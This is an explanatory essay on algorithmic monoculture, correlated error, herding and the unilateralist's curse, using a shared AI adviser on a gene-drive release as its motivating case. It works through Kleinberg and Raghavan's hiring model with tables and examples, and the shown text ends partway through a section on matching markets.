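# Algorithmic monoculture and outcome homogenization as models of shared AI advice

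## Shared advice, correlated error and the unilateralist's curse

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Most research on it concerns hiring and lending, where many firms screen applicants with software from a few vendors and a flaw in that software can get the same person rejected everywhere. Decisions with far higher stakes can have the same structure.

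Suppose five governments can each release mosquitoes that carry a gene drive, a genetic alteration that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit (an ordinary gene passes to about half). The altered mosquitoes might no longer spread malaria, but they might also do lasting damage to ecosystems. Because they breed and travel on their own, no government could recall them, and a single release would decide the outcome for every country. All five governments want what is best for the world. Before deciding, each asks the same AI system whether a release would be safe.

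These governments have a shared adviser, meaning that several actors consult one AI system, or near-copies of it, on the same question. Whether they are better off than with five separate panels of experts depends partly on accuracy and partly on correlated error. Accuracy is how often or how closely a single judge's judgments match the truth. Correlated error, usually written ρ, is the tendency of a group's members to be wrong on the same occasions. At ρ = 0 the errors are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't indicate whether another has also made one. At ρ = 1 the members are always wrong together.

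Suppose five advisers each wrongly pass a dangerous organism as safe one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all five will pass the same dangerous organism about once in 100,000 times. If they are copies of one system, all five will pass it one time in ten. Individually, each adviser is equally accurate in both cases.

### Monoculture, homogenization and herding

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines monoculture as reliance on one algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) widens the definition to include different systems that share components, such as training data or an underlying model. The wider definition is more useful for AI advice, because two governments might buy differently named products that run on the same base model. Polyculture is the opposite condition, in which decision-makers use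 different algorithms or their own separate judgments.

This can lead to outcome homogenization, a term Bommasani and colleagues introduced for cases where the same people or groups get a bad result from every decision-maker they deal with. They call it a systemic failure when every decision-maker fails the same individual, such as an applicant who gets no interview at any company. In the mosquito example, a systemic failure would be all five governments judging a dangerous organism safe, or turning down a safe and valuable one.

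Monoculture describes what the decision-makers have in common, and homogenization describes the results. Either can occur without the other. Hiring managers who had never seen a screening algorithm could still reject the same people because they shared prejudices, and Bommasani and colleagues say that homogenization may arise without monoculture. Conversely, companies that buy from one vendor may each combine its recommendation with different information and choose different people. Bommasani and colleagues therefore treat the link as a hypothesis, and when they tested it, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more uniform, but sharing a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks) did so only under some methods of adaptation.

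Herding, in which people copy what they see others do, is a third way for a whole group to be wrong together, and economists have studied it for much longer. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines a herd as everyone behaving alike from some point on, and an information cascade as a situation in which it is best for a person to act without regard to their own private information. A cascade can start with the third person to choose. Suppose investors decide one after another whether to back a project, and each has one private clue and can see what earlier investors did but not why. If the first two invest, the third should invest even if her own clue is bad, because the first investor must have had a good clue, which cancels hers, and the second probably had one too. The fourth investor learns nothing from the third's decision, so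 he faces the same choice she did, and from then on nobody's private clue reaches anyone else.

A group of investors can do poorly even though each one reasons correctly. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, calculate that when each clue is right 55% of the time, the group settles on the wrong choice with probability 0.434. A lone investor following her own clue would be wrong with probability 0.45, so the whole line of investors does barely better than one.

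Governments that share an adviser can make the same mistake without copying one another. All five could decide at the same time, without communicating, and still approve the same dangerous mosquito. Their situation is closer to what Bikhchandani and Sharma call spurious herding, where people who face similar problems with similar information make similar decisions. Hiding the actors' decisions from one another until all have decided would prevent a cascade but would not correct a common source of error. Bikhchandani and Sharma regard spurious herding as efficient, which is true in their example, because investors ought to react alike if interest rates really have risen. An AI's verdict on a new organism differs from a rise in interest rates because the verdict itself may be false.

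The word monoculture comes from farming. By 1970 almost all hybrid corn in the United States carried the same inherited trait, and it became what *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens* calls "the perfect host" for a previously unknown race of fungus. Farmers may not have known how uniform their fields were. *Hybrid Seeds in History and Historiography* quotes Mooney, a critic of the seed corporations, who complained in 1979 that the many brand names had disguised this uniformity. Computer security specialists borrowed the comparison to warn that one piece of malware could bring down every machine that runs the same software.

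Some of those specialists think the comparison is misleading. Schneier on Security's *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) argues that one operating system locked down by experts is safer than two in less expert hands, and that biological diversity rests on hundreds of varieties, so "two is little better than one". Birman and Schneider's *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) argues that a single system with automatic variation between its copies is a sensible defence. Both objections concern attackers and sudden shocks, but Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that even without a shock, firms can choose worse by sharing an algorithm that is more accurate than their separate judgments.

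### The unilateralist's curse

How much harm a group's mistakes do also depends on its decision rule, meaning whether one member, a majority or all must judge an act worthwhile before it happens. In the mosquito example, one member is enough. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses this kind of rule. It calls a situation unilateralist if each member of a group can undertake or spoil an initiative regardless of what the others do. The most optimistic member then decides for everyone. If the initiative is harmful, that member is also the most mistaken, so harmful initiatives go ahead too often, which is the unilateralist's curse.

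Their clearest historical case is also a self-spreading release. In the mid-nineteenth century, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, which had almost none. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two, reportedly remarking that a few rabbits could do little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Gene drives are also on their list of cases, and there the curse can operate twice, on the decision to release an organism and on the decision to publish the method for making it.

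The model is short. Let V\* be the true value of the initiative to the world, negative if it does net harm. N actors each form an estimate of V\*, and each estimate equals V\* plus a random error d. An actor goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. The derivation then has three steps:

1. When V\* is negative, an actor wrongly goes ahead only if d is larger than −V\*. The probability of that is 1 − F(−V\*), so the actor rightly holds back with probability F(−V\*).
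2. If the errors are independent, the probability that all N actors hold back is F(−V\*) multiplied by itself N times, or F(−V\*)^N.
3. The probability that at least one goes ahead is therefore 1 − F(−V\*)^N.

Bostrom and colleagues assume that errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so V\* = −1 is a harm about as large as the typical error in judging it. F(1) is 0.841, so one actor alone makes the mistake 15.9% of the time. With five actors, the chance that at least one makes it is 57.8%. Bostrom and colleagues write that this chance passes 50% at four actors, but the formula gives 49.9% for four, so it takes five.

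| Number of actors | Mild harm (V\* = −0.5) | V\* = −1 | Severe harm (V\* = −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 52.2% | 29.2% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 77.1% | 49.9% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 57.8% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 82.2% | 20.6% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 96.8% | 36.9% |

The last row corresponds to one of their hypothetical cases, in which any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the planet by emitting sulphate aerosols. Nineteen judge it unwise, but the twentieth does it. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, proved that the probability of a wrongful act rises towards certainty as actors join, unless errors have an upper limit and the harm is too large for any error within that limit to hide.

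Every actor in this calculation wants the common good, and their errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic, so the tilt toward action comes entirely from the decision rule. If the initiative is good, the same rule helps the group. At V\* = +1, a lone actor misses the opportunity 15.9% of the time, while five independent actors all miss it about once in 10,000 times. Bostrom and colleagues compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who has most overestimated the prize. They contrast it with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result that the majority verdict of many independent, moderately competent judges is very likely right. The two differ because a majority vote follows the middle of the group, while the outcome in a unilateralist situation depends on its most extreme member.

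The curse also applies in reverse when any member can block an initiative. The most pessimistic member then decides, and too many good initiatives are blocked. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, though they note that some vetoes reflect national interest rather than honest error. Under the same assumptions as before, five well-meaning members with a veto each would block an initiative of value +1 in 57.8% of cases.

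### Remedies and objections

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone who acts for the common good in a unilateralist situation should become less likely to act alone, by just enough to remove the curse. Actors can comply by pooling their evidence and reasoning, if they know of one another and are able to share it. They can also hold a majority vote and abide by it, or let one arbitrarily chosen member, such as the tallest, decide for all. In their five-actor example, letting the tallest member decide removes much of the loss, and majority voting comes close to what actors who knew the true value would achieve.

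Actors who cannot communicate can instead require a higher estimate before they act. If each actor starts with no reason to expect good rather than harm, and the errors are as above, two actors should each go ahead only when their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four actors only when it exceeds 1. With four actors, a threshold of 1 lowers the chance of a wrongful act at V\* = −1 from 49.9% to 8.8%. However, the four also pass up an initiative of value +1 about 6% of the time, which they would almost never have done before.

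Bostrom and colleagues cite a research pause as a practical precedent. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its dangers together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar Conference produced guidelines in February 1975. Some philosophers have proposed a much longer pause, a "long reflection" in which humanity would put off irreversible choices until it had thought them through.

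One objection to the curse is that it afflicts only naive people. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong that applies a model by the political economists Feddersen and Pesendorfer, describes scientists who must each decide whether to publish a risky discovery. A scientist's choice matters only if all the others stay silent. If the others follow their own impressions, their silence means that they all think publication harmful, so a sensible scientist with a favourable impression should stay silent too. But if everyone reasons this way, silence carries no information, and the scientist again has reason to act on their own impression. The stable solution is for those with a favourable impression to publish with some probability less than one.

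The post's example has fifteen scientists whose impressions are right 75% of the time. Solving its condition gives each scientist with a favourable impression a probability of about 15% of publishing. Somebody then publishes a harmful paper in roughly 43% of cases, compared with nearly 99% if all fifteen follow their impressions. A majority vote would do far better, erring less than 2% of the time. The post also acknowledges that evidence on whether people reason like this is mixed. In jury experiments, individual behaviour fitted the theory better than group verdicts did. The objection therefore limits the curse but does not eliminate it. The objection also assumes independent errors, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the post.

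Other critics accept the arithmetic but doubt that it matters much in practice. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that powerful actors already exchange their estimates through institutions such as treaty negotiations, and that the curse is most serious for tail risks, under-regulated areas and new technologies. Another LessWrong post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, goes further and argues that people who defied their peers, among them Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, did so much good that a norm against acting alone would mainly slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues had already granted that the historical record might favour unilateralists, but suggested that their successes may simply be more memorable than their failures, and that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting excessive deference. The case for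 unilateralism is also weaker for self-spreading organisms, because most innovations can be stopped if they fail, but Austin's rabbits could not be. The mosquito example is the kind of case in which Armstrong thinks the curse matters.

A shared adviser changes the second step of the calculation, which raises F(−V\*) to the power of the number of actors. That step is valid only if the actors' errors are independent. If five governments all adopt one AI's answer, they share a single error, and the chance of a wrongful release at V\* = −1 falls from 57.8% to 15.9%, the figure for one actor of the same accuracy. Bostrom and colleagues note in passing that the curse disappears if all agents make the same estimate. In a footnote to the 2013 version, they acknowledge that real actors' information is probably not independent, but they leave this out because it would make the model far more complex.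 Real governments would also weigh the AI's answer against their own experts' views, so their errors would be only partly correlated.

If everyone obeys one adviser, the effect is the same as a rule that the tallest member decides. Bostrom and colleagues noted that such a rule leaves the group with no protection against errors in that one member's judgment, and the same is true of the adviser. Voting would not restore the protection. If five governments had each accepted the AI's answer, a vote among them would count that answer five times. A comment beneath *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* describes a similar case, in which 90% of a population take their opinion on some question from one guru. A simple head count makes the guru's view the majority view and anyone who departs from it a unilateralist, even if the remaining 10% follow many different teachers and all agree that the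 guru is wrong.

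## Why a more accurate shared algorithm can lower the quality of collective decisions

Governments would presumably consult a shared AI adviser because its judgments were better than their own experts'. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that sharing a more accurate algorithm can do harm even without a shock. In their model, two firms each choose between a private method of judging job candidates and a more accurate algorithm that both can use. Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both may adopt it even when they would have hired better people between them by keeping their private methods. Two firms cannot hire the same person, which limits how directly the result applies to governments facing a common danger.

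### The model

Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. Each firm instead relies on a ranking of the candidates that may contain mistakes. It can produce its own private ranking (Kleinberg and Raghavan imagine human evaluators) or buy one from the only vendor of algorithmic rankings. The two private rankings are equally accurate, and their errors are independent. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but if both firms buy it, they get the same ranking.

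Each firm knows how accurate each kind of ranking is and chooses one. The firms then hire in random order. The first takes the top person on its list, and the second takes the highest-ranked person on its own list who is still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan call the combined value of the two hires social welfare.

Both firms must follow their lists. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, by Robert Kleinberg (not Jon Kleinberg, Raghavan's coauthor), Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), relaxes this rule and finds that, under weak assumptions, a firm free to hire anyone still has no reason to depart from its list. The rule matters more when firms hinder one another by pursuing the same people. In that setting, *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports large gains when firms use a common ranking strategically instead of simply following it.

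To work out what the firms will get, one needs to know how likely each mistaken ranking is. The Mallows model, which dates from 1957, gives a simple answer. It counts the pairs of candidates that a ranking places in the wrong order and makes the ranking less likely by a factor of φ for each such pair. If d is the number of wrong pairs, then

Pr[ranking] = φ^(−d) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. At φ = 1 every ranking is equally likely, and as φ grows the correct ranking becomes almost certain.

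### A worked example

Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, Ana (worth 2), Ben (worth 1) and Cal (worth 0). Hiring at random would give the firms a total value of 2 on average, and hiring the best two candidates would give them 3. Private rankings have accuracy φ = 2, and the shared ranking has φ = 2.2.

| Ranking | Wrong pairs | Private (φ = 2) | Shared (φ = 2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
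| Ana, Ben, Cal | 0 | 38.1% | 41.4% |
| Ana, Cal, Ben | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| Ben, Ana, Cal | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| Ben, Cal, Ana | 2 | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Cal, Ana, Ben | 2 | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Cal, Ben, Ana | 3 | 4.8% | 3.9% |

The shared ranking is better for whoever hires first. It puts Ana on top 60.2% of the time, compared with 57.1% for a private ranking, and the average value of the first hire rises from 1.429 to 1.478.

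Sharing a ranking makes the second hire worse on average. The firm that hires second always takes the second name on the shared list, and Ana and Cal are equally likely to be in that position, so the hire is worth exactly 1 on average, however accurate the list is. With two private rankings, the second hire is worth 1.054 on average. Adding the first hire gives a total of 1.478 + 1.000 = 2.478 when the firms share and 1.429 + 1.054 = 2.483 when they don't.

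Each firm nevertheless prefers the shared ranking. Before the draw, a firm is equally likely to hire first or second, so it compares the averages over both positions:

| Average value of a firm's own hire | Rival uses private ranking | Rival uses shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses private ranking | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| Firm uses shared ranking | 1.282 | 1.239 |

The lower figure is larger in both columns, so buying the shared ranking is strictly dominant, meaning that it is better for each firm whatever the other does. Both firms therefore buy it and get 1.239 each, although each would have got 1.241 if neither had bought it.

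Breaking down the second firm's hire by which candidate the first firm has already taken shows where the loss arises. In the figures below, the first firm has used the shared ranking, and the second firm's result from that same ranking is compared with what it would get from a private one.

| Already hired | How often | Second hire, same shared list | Second hire, private list |
|---|---|---|---|
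| Ana | 60.2% | 0.688 | 0.667 |
| Ben | 27.4% | 1.375 | 1.524 |
| Cal | 12.4% | 1.688 | 1.667 |
| Average | | 1.000 | 1.026 |

If the first firm has hired Ana or Cal, the second firm does slightly better with the shared list than with a private ranking, because the shared list is more accurate. The whole loss comes from cases where the first firm has mistakenly hired Ben, leaving the second firm to choose between Ana and Cal. In these cases the shared list already has Ben at the top, so placing Cal above Ana adds just one more wrong pair, and this happens 31.3% of the time. In a private ranking, placing Cal above Ana always means at least two wrong pairs, because Ben must also be out of order with one of them. A private ranking makes this mistake only 23.8% of the time, even though it is less accurate overall.

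A firm still adopts the shared ranking because part of the resulting loss falls on its rival. Suppose the rival already uses the shared ranking. By switching to it too, a firm gains 0.049 if it hires first and loses 0.026 if it hires second, an average gain of about 0.012. But whenever the switching firm hires first, it now takes the rival's top-ranked candidate, and the value of the rival's hire falls from 1.085 to 1.000. The rival's average loss over both orders is about 0.043. The firm has no reason to count that loss, so it switches even though the combined value falls by 0.031.

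When only one firm adopts the algorithm, the total rises to 2.509, the highest in the table, because the firms' rankings are still independent and the algorithm's is better than the other firm's. When the second firm adopts it too, the total falls by more than it rose. This outcome also depends on neither firm knowing which will hire first. A firm that knew it would hire second would keep its private ranking, which would give it 1.026 instead of 1.000, and the total would be 2.503.

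### The theorem and its two conditions

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the result in the example does not depend on its particular numbers. Their theorem covers any family of random rankings that has an accuracy parameter, θ, and meets three conditions. The probability of each ranking must change smoothly with θ. The probability of the correct ranking must approach 1 as θ grows without limit. Finally, a higher θ must give a better first choice on average, and one at least as good on average when some candidates have been removed. The Mallows model meets these conditions with θ = φ − 1.

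Two further conditions matter most. They use π₁ for the value of the top candidate in a ranking π, π₂ for the value of the next one, and E for the average over all the rankings that might come up.

**Preference for the first position.** Take two independent rankings π and σ of the same accuracy, and look only at cases where they disagree about who is best. The condition is that

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0.

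When a second opinion disagrees with a ranking's first choice, that first choice is still better on average than the ranking's second choice.

**Preference for weaker competition.** Let σ be a ranking of higher accuracy, and let π and τ be independent rankings of the same lower accuracy. Write π₁^(−σ₁) for the value of the best candidate in π after removing the one that σ puts first. The condition is that

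E[π₁^(−σ₁)] < E[π₁^(−τ₁)].

A firm that hires second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because the first firm is then more likely to pass over a good candidate.

Preference for the first position is equivalent to the second firm preferring its own ranking to an equally accurate copy of its rival's. Suppose the first firm has used σ. If the second firm also uses σ, it gets σ₂. If it uses its own ranking, π, it gets π₁ when the two rankings disagree about the top candidate and π₂ when they agree. When they agree, π₂ and σ₂ have the same average value, so the choice makes no difference. When they disagree, σ₂ has the same average value as π₂, so using π gains π₁ − π₂ on average. The condition holds exactly when that gain is positive.

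Kleinberg and Raghavan illustrate the point with a hiring committee that has two posts to fill. The committee ranks the candidates and hires its first choice. It can then either hire its second choice or meet again the next day, rank everyone again and hire the highest-ranked candidate remaining. Whenever the condition holds, the committee should meet again.

The condition is not obvious, because a second opinion that disagrees with the first choice is a reason to doubt that choice. The condition requires that this doubt not be strong enough to make the second choice look better. In the Mallows model, a ranking with Ana first and Cal second is φ times as likely as one with Cal first and Ana second. But a second opinion is less likely to disagree with Ana than with Cal, so looking only at cases of disagreement removes a larger share of the correctly ordered cases. At φ = 2, the two effects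 cancel exactly for Ana and Cal. The correct order remains more likely for Ana and Ben and for Ben and Cal, and overall the second firm gains 0.054 from having its own ranking.

If both conditions hold, then by Theorem 1, for any private accuracy θ_P there is a higher shared accuracy θ_S at which using the shared ranking is strictly dominant for both firms, even though social welfare would be higher if both used private rankings. The theorem doesn't establish this for every θ_S above θ_P.

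### How the proof works

The proof compares three quantities as the shared algorithm improves and the private rankings stay as they are. Write U_S and U_P for the average value of the first hire when the first firm uses the shared or a private ranking. For the second hire, use two letters, the first for the first firm's ranking and the second for the second firm's own, so that U_SP is what a firm with a private ranking gets after a rival has hired from the shared one. Then let

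- f = U_S + U_SS, for a firm that uses the shared ranking when its rival does too;
- g = U_P + U_SP, for a firm that stays private when its rival uses the shared ranking;
- h = U_P + U_PP, for a firm that stays private when its rival is private too.

Each of these quantities is the sum of what a firm gets when it hires first and what it gets when it hires second, so the firm's average is half that sum. Since the two firms are alike, f is also the total value of both hires when both firms use the shared algorithm, and h is the total when both use private evaluations.

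1. Against a private rival, the shared ranking is always the better choice. The rival's hire has nothing to do with the shared list, so the more accurate list gives a better hire in either position. A firm's decision therefore turns on what it would do against a rival that shares, which means on whether f is greater than g.
2. If the shared ranking is no more accurate than a private one, f is less than g. Hiring first is worth the same either way, and preference for the first position implies that a firm hiring second does better with an independent ranking.
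3. If the shared ranking is nearly perfect, f is greater than g. Since f and g both change smoothly as the algorithm improves, there must be some accuracy θ\* in between at which they are equal. At that point a firm with a sharing rival doesn't mind which ranking it uses.
4. At θ\*, sharing gives a total of f, which equals g. But preference for weaker competition implies that g is less than h, since staying private is worth less when the rival is more accurate. So f is less than h, and the firms would do better if both were private.
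5. Raising the accuracy slightly above θ\* makes f greater than g while leaving it below h. Sharing is now strictly dominant, and the total is still lower than with private rankings.

In the example with Ana, Ben and Cal, the point of indifference θ\* corresponds to φ of about 2.137. The table gives half of f, g and h, which is what one firm can expect from its hire.

| Accuracy of shared ranking (φ) | Both share (f/2) | Private against a sharing rival (g/2) | Both private (h/2) |
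|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.214 | 1.241 | 1.241 |
| 2.1 | 1.227 | 1.234 | 1.241 |
| 2.2 | 1.239 | 1.227 | 1.241 |
| 2.3 | 1.250 | 1.221 | 1.241 |

At φ = 2.1, a firm does better with its private ranking when its rival uses the shared algorithm, so the firms do not both adopt it. Kleinberg and Raghavan find that in this region either only one firm uses the algorithm or each firm uses it with some probability. At φ = 2.3 both firms adopt the algorithm, and sharing it now gives better results than two private rankings. The paradox occurs between these values, from about 2.137 to 2.224, where the algorithm is good enough to attract both firms but not good enough to make up for the independent judgment they give up.

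### The likeness to Braess's paradox

Kleinberg and Raghavan compare their result to Braess' paradox in traffic. In 1968 Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can make every journey slower when each driver picks the fastest route. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) gives a version with six drivers travelling between two towns by two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch, which takes 10 units of time for every car on it, and a wide stretch, which takes 50 units plus one for every car. The narrow stretch comes first on one route and last on the other. With three cars on each route, every trip takes 30 + 53 = 83 units. *The Braess Paradox in Dynamic Traffic* (2022) gives the same figure.

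Now suppose the authorities build a short link between the midpoints, which adds 10 units to a trip plus one for every car using it. Drivers can use it to travel on both narrow stretches and avoid the wide ones. The first driver to try it has a total of 30 + 11 + 40 = 81 units, two fewer than before. Other drivers have the same reason to switch, and traffic settles with two cars on each of the three possible routes. Every trip then totals 92 units. No driver can do better by changing route alone, even though all six were better off before the link opened.

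The algorithm is like the new link in Braess's paradox. Each firm does better by adopting it, whatever the other firm does, but when both adopt it, both end up worse off than before it existed. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) places Braess's paradox in the same class as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leads to an outcome that is worse for both than another possible one. The payoffs in the hiring example have the order of a prisoner's dilemma. A firm gets 1.282 if it alone uses the shared algorithm, 1.241 if neither firm does, 1.239 if both do, and 1.227 if only the other firm does.

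The best policy differs between the traffic and hiring examples. In the traffic example, even the first driver to use the link raises the total travel time, from 498 to 524, because the extra car on a narrow stretch slows three others, so closing the link is the best remedy. In the hiring example, the first firm to use the algorithm raises the total value, and only the second lowers it. Banning the algorithm would restore the 2.483 of two private rankings, but the firms could reach 2.509 if just one of them used it.

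Both paradoxes also occur only within a certain range of conditions. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) reports that when traffic is heavy enough, no drivers use the new road. In hiring, the paradox disappears when the algorithm is accurate enough.

### Which kinds of error produce the effect

How general the result is depends on how evaluators make mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the Mallows model always satisfies both conditions, whatever the candidates are worth. They advise caution in interpreting this, because the model's errors don't depend on how much the candidates differ in value. The model is just as likely to rank Cal above Ana when she is worth slightly more than he is as when she is worth a million times more. Real evaluators presumably notice large differences more often than small ones.

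Random utility models, which originated in psychology in the 1920s, allow for this. An evaluator gives each candidate a score equal to the true value plus a random error, then ranks the candidates by score. Kleinberg and Raghavan write the score as x + ε/θ, where x is the true value and ε is an error with a standard deviation of 1. Higher accuracy θ means smaller errors, and candidates whose true values are far apart are seldom ranked in the wrong order.

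Whether these models satisfy the conditions depends on the distribution of the errors. With three candidates, both conditions hold if the errors follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) or a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails. The proof uses the fact that the top-ranked candidate's score is a ceiling on the other two scores. With Gaussian and Laplace errors, knowing that two scores fell below a ceiling never makes their order more reliable and usually makes it less so. In the extreme Laplace case, where the ceiling lies below both candidates' true values, their order is no better than a coin toss. If the second firm uses the shared list, the order of the two remaining candidates is subject to this ceiling, which a fresh private ranking would avoid.

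The proof does not extend to larger pools. In simulations with 15 candidates with values drawn from a uniform distribution, Laplace errors violated preference for the first position, and the second firm did better by copying its rival than by using an equally accurate ranking of its own. Whether Gaussian errors always satisfy the conditions for more than three candidates is an open question.

Other kinds of error break the conditions even with three candidates. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's counterexamples, the candidates are worth 1.75, 0.5 and 0, and each score is usually exact but occasionally one point too high or too low. The best candidate loses first place only if two scores are wrong at once. A list that ranks the best candidate first is slightly more likely to have the other two in the right order, so the second firm gains about 0.0008 by using the same list as the first.

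Preference for weaker competition can fail too. Suppose three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 0, and evaluation errors are nearly always about one point up or down but very occasionally about ten. The more accurate evaluator hires the best candidate no more often than the less accurate one, but when it misses the best candidate, it more often hires the middle one and less often the worst. That helps the firm that hires next. If the middle candidate is gone, this second firm can easily tell 3 from 0 and gets about 3. If the worst is gone, it sometimes confuses 3 with 2 and gets about 2.75 on average. The second firm is therefore better off following a more accurate rival, contrary to the condition.

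In the Plackett–Luce model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. The model builds a ranking one place at a time, choosing among the remaining candidates with probabilities proportional to exp(θx), so better candidates are more likely to come next. It is equivalent to a random utility model with Gumbel-distributed errors. If Ana has already been hired and θ = 1, the chance that Ben ranks ahead of Cal is e/(e + 1), or about 73%, whether the firm continues down the old list or draws up a new one. An independent ranking of equal accuracy therefore has no advantage, and every firm should use the most accurate ranking available.

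Given these results, the case against shared algorithms depends on whether a real evaluator's second choice is less reliable than a fresh evaluation of the same candidates, which is an empirical question. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that anyone who can simulate the errors and the candidate values can test both conditions directly, without a general proof.

### How large the effect is in their examples

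The effects Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are mostly small. With three candidates whose values come from a uniform distribution centred on zero, and with Gaussian errors, they find a case in which sharing lowers total value by about 4%. In the example with Ana, Ben and Cal, the loss is 0.005 out of 2.483, or about 0.2%.

Percentages of this kind depend heavily on where zero lies. If Ana, Ben and Cal were worth 1, 0 and −1, a random hire would be worth nothing on average. Every firm would make the same choices as before and the gap would still be 0.005, but the total with private rankings would be only 0.483, so the loss would be 1.1% of that total. If some candidates cost a firm more than they produce, a shared algorithm can even turn a positive total into a negative one. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if no candidate does, the best achievable total is at most twice what the firms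 get in equilibrium.

The paradox can also occur with three firms. Kleinberg and Raghavan computed a case with three firms and four candidates, with candidate values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a private accuracy φ of 1.75 and a shared accuracy of 2. All three firms choose the shared ranking and get about 0.551 each on average, compared with about 0.552 if they had all used private rankings. Perfect rankings would have given them 0.600 and random hiring 0.500. Kleinberg and Raghavan have not proved that such cases exist for every private accuracy when there are more than two firms.

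With more firms, the best pattern of adoption becomes hard to predict. Kleinberg and Raghavan also computed what five firms would do if they took turns hiring from six candidates, in a fixed order known to all of them. If the private rankings are at least as accurate as the shared one, no firm can do better than to use its private ranking. If the shared ranking is only slightly better, the first firm uses it and the other four use their private rankings. If it is much better, all five use it. In between, each of the 16 possible patterns in which the first firm uses the shared ranking occurs for some pair of accuracies. In some of these patterns the firms alternate, with a later firm using the shared ranking after an earlier one has avoided it.

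*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes the gap as modest and stresses that it appears only under particular conditions. This is a more cautious view of the result than the 2021 paper's, although Raghavan is an author of both. The 2021 paper had pointed out that firms might never notice a loss this small. A crop failure or a software outage reveals that everyone was relying on the same thing, but two firms that each adopt a better ranking and hire slightly worse people see no such event. If either firm checked, it would find that giving up the algorithm while the other kept it would make its own hiring worse.

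## How large the loss is and when it disappears

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are mostly small, but those examples have only two or three firms. With many firms the loss can be much larger. Peng and Garg show in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* that as the number of firms grows, firms that evaluate applicants independently come to hire almost exactly the best people, even though each firm's evaluations stay as unreliable as before. Firms that share one algorithm do not improve at all. However, independent evaluation becomes worse than sharing an algorithm if evaluators occasionally make enormous errors, and its advantage shrinks if firms can choose their own advice or if one algorithm can combine many opinions.

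### Many firms and one cutoff

In the model, every applicant has a true value v, which is the same for all firms, and there are fewer jobs than applicants. A firm sees only an estimate, v + X, where X is a random error. If the firms share an algorithm, they all see the same estimate of each applicant. If they evaluate independently, each firm's estimate has its own error. Each applicant ranks the firms at random. The market then settles into a stable matching, in which no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to what they already have.

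A stable matching in this model works like a pass mark. Each firm has a cutoff and makes offers to everyone whose estimate is above it, and each applicant accepts the offer they like best. The cutoff has to be at the level where firms fill exactly the jobs they have. Because the firms are alike, they all have the same cutoff, P. An applicant therefore gets a job

- under a shared algorithm, if v + X > P;
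- under independent evaluation by m firms, if v + max(X₁, …, Xₘ) > P.

When firms evaluate applicants independently, an applicant needs only one favourable estimate to get a job. Everyone has more chances of a lucky estimate than under a shared algorithm, so the cutoff P must be higher, or the firms would have more takers than jobs.

The most optimistic judge decides here, as in the unilateralist's curse, but the group does well because competition for a fixed number of jobs raises the cutoff as firms join. The rising cutoff has the same effect as the higher threshold that Bostrom and colleagues recommend to actors who cannot communicate.

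A high cutoff selects the best applicants only if their highest estimates are reliably above other applicants'. Suppose one applicant is better than another by about 0.7 standard deviations of the errors. The weaker applicant can get a job while the stronger gets none only if the weaker one's highest estimate exceeds the stronger one's. The table gives the chance of that for four kinds of error. Uniform errors have a hard upper limit, exponential errors have a fatter tail than Gaussian ones, and Pareto errors are usually small but occasionally enormous.

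| Number of firms | Uniform | Gaussian | Exponential | Pareto (shape 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 31% | 25% | 15% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% | 32% | 27% |
| 25 | 0.2% | 16% | 33% | 36% |
| Limit | 0% | 0% | 33% | 50% |

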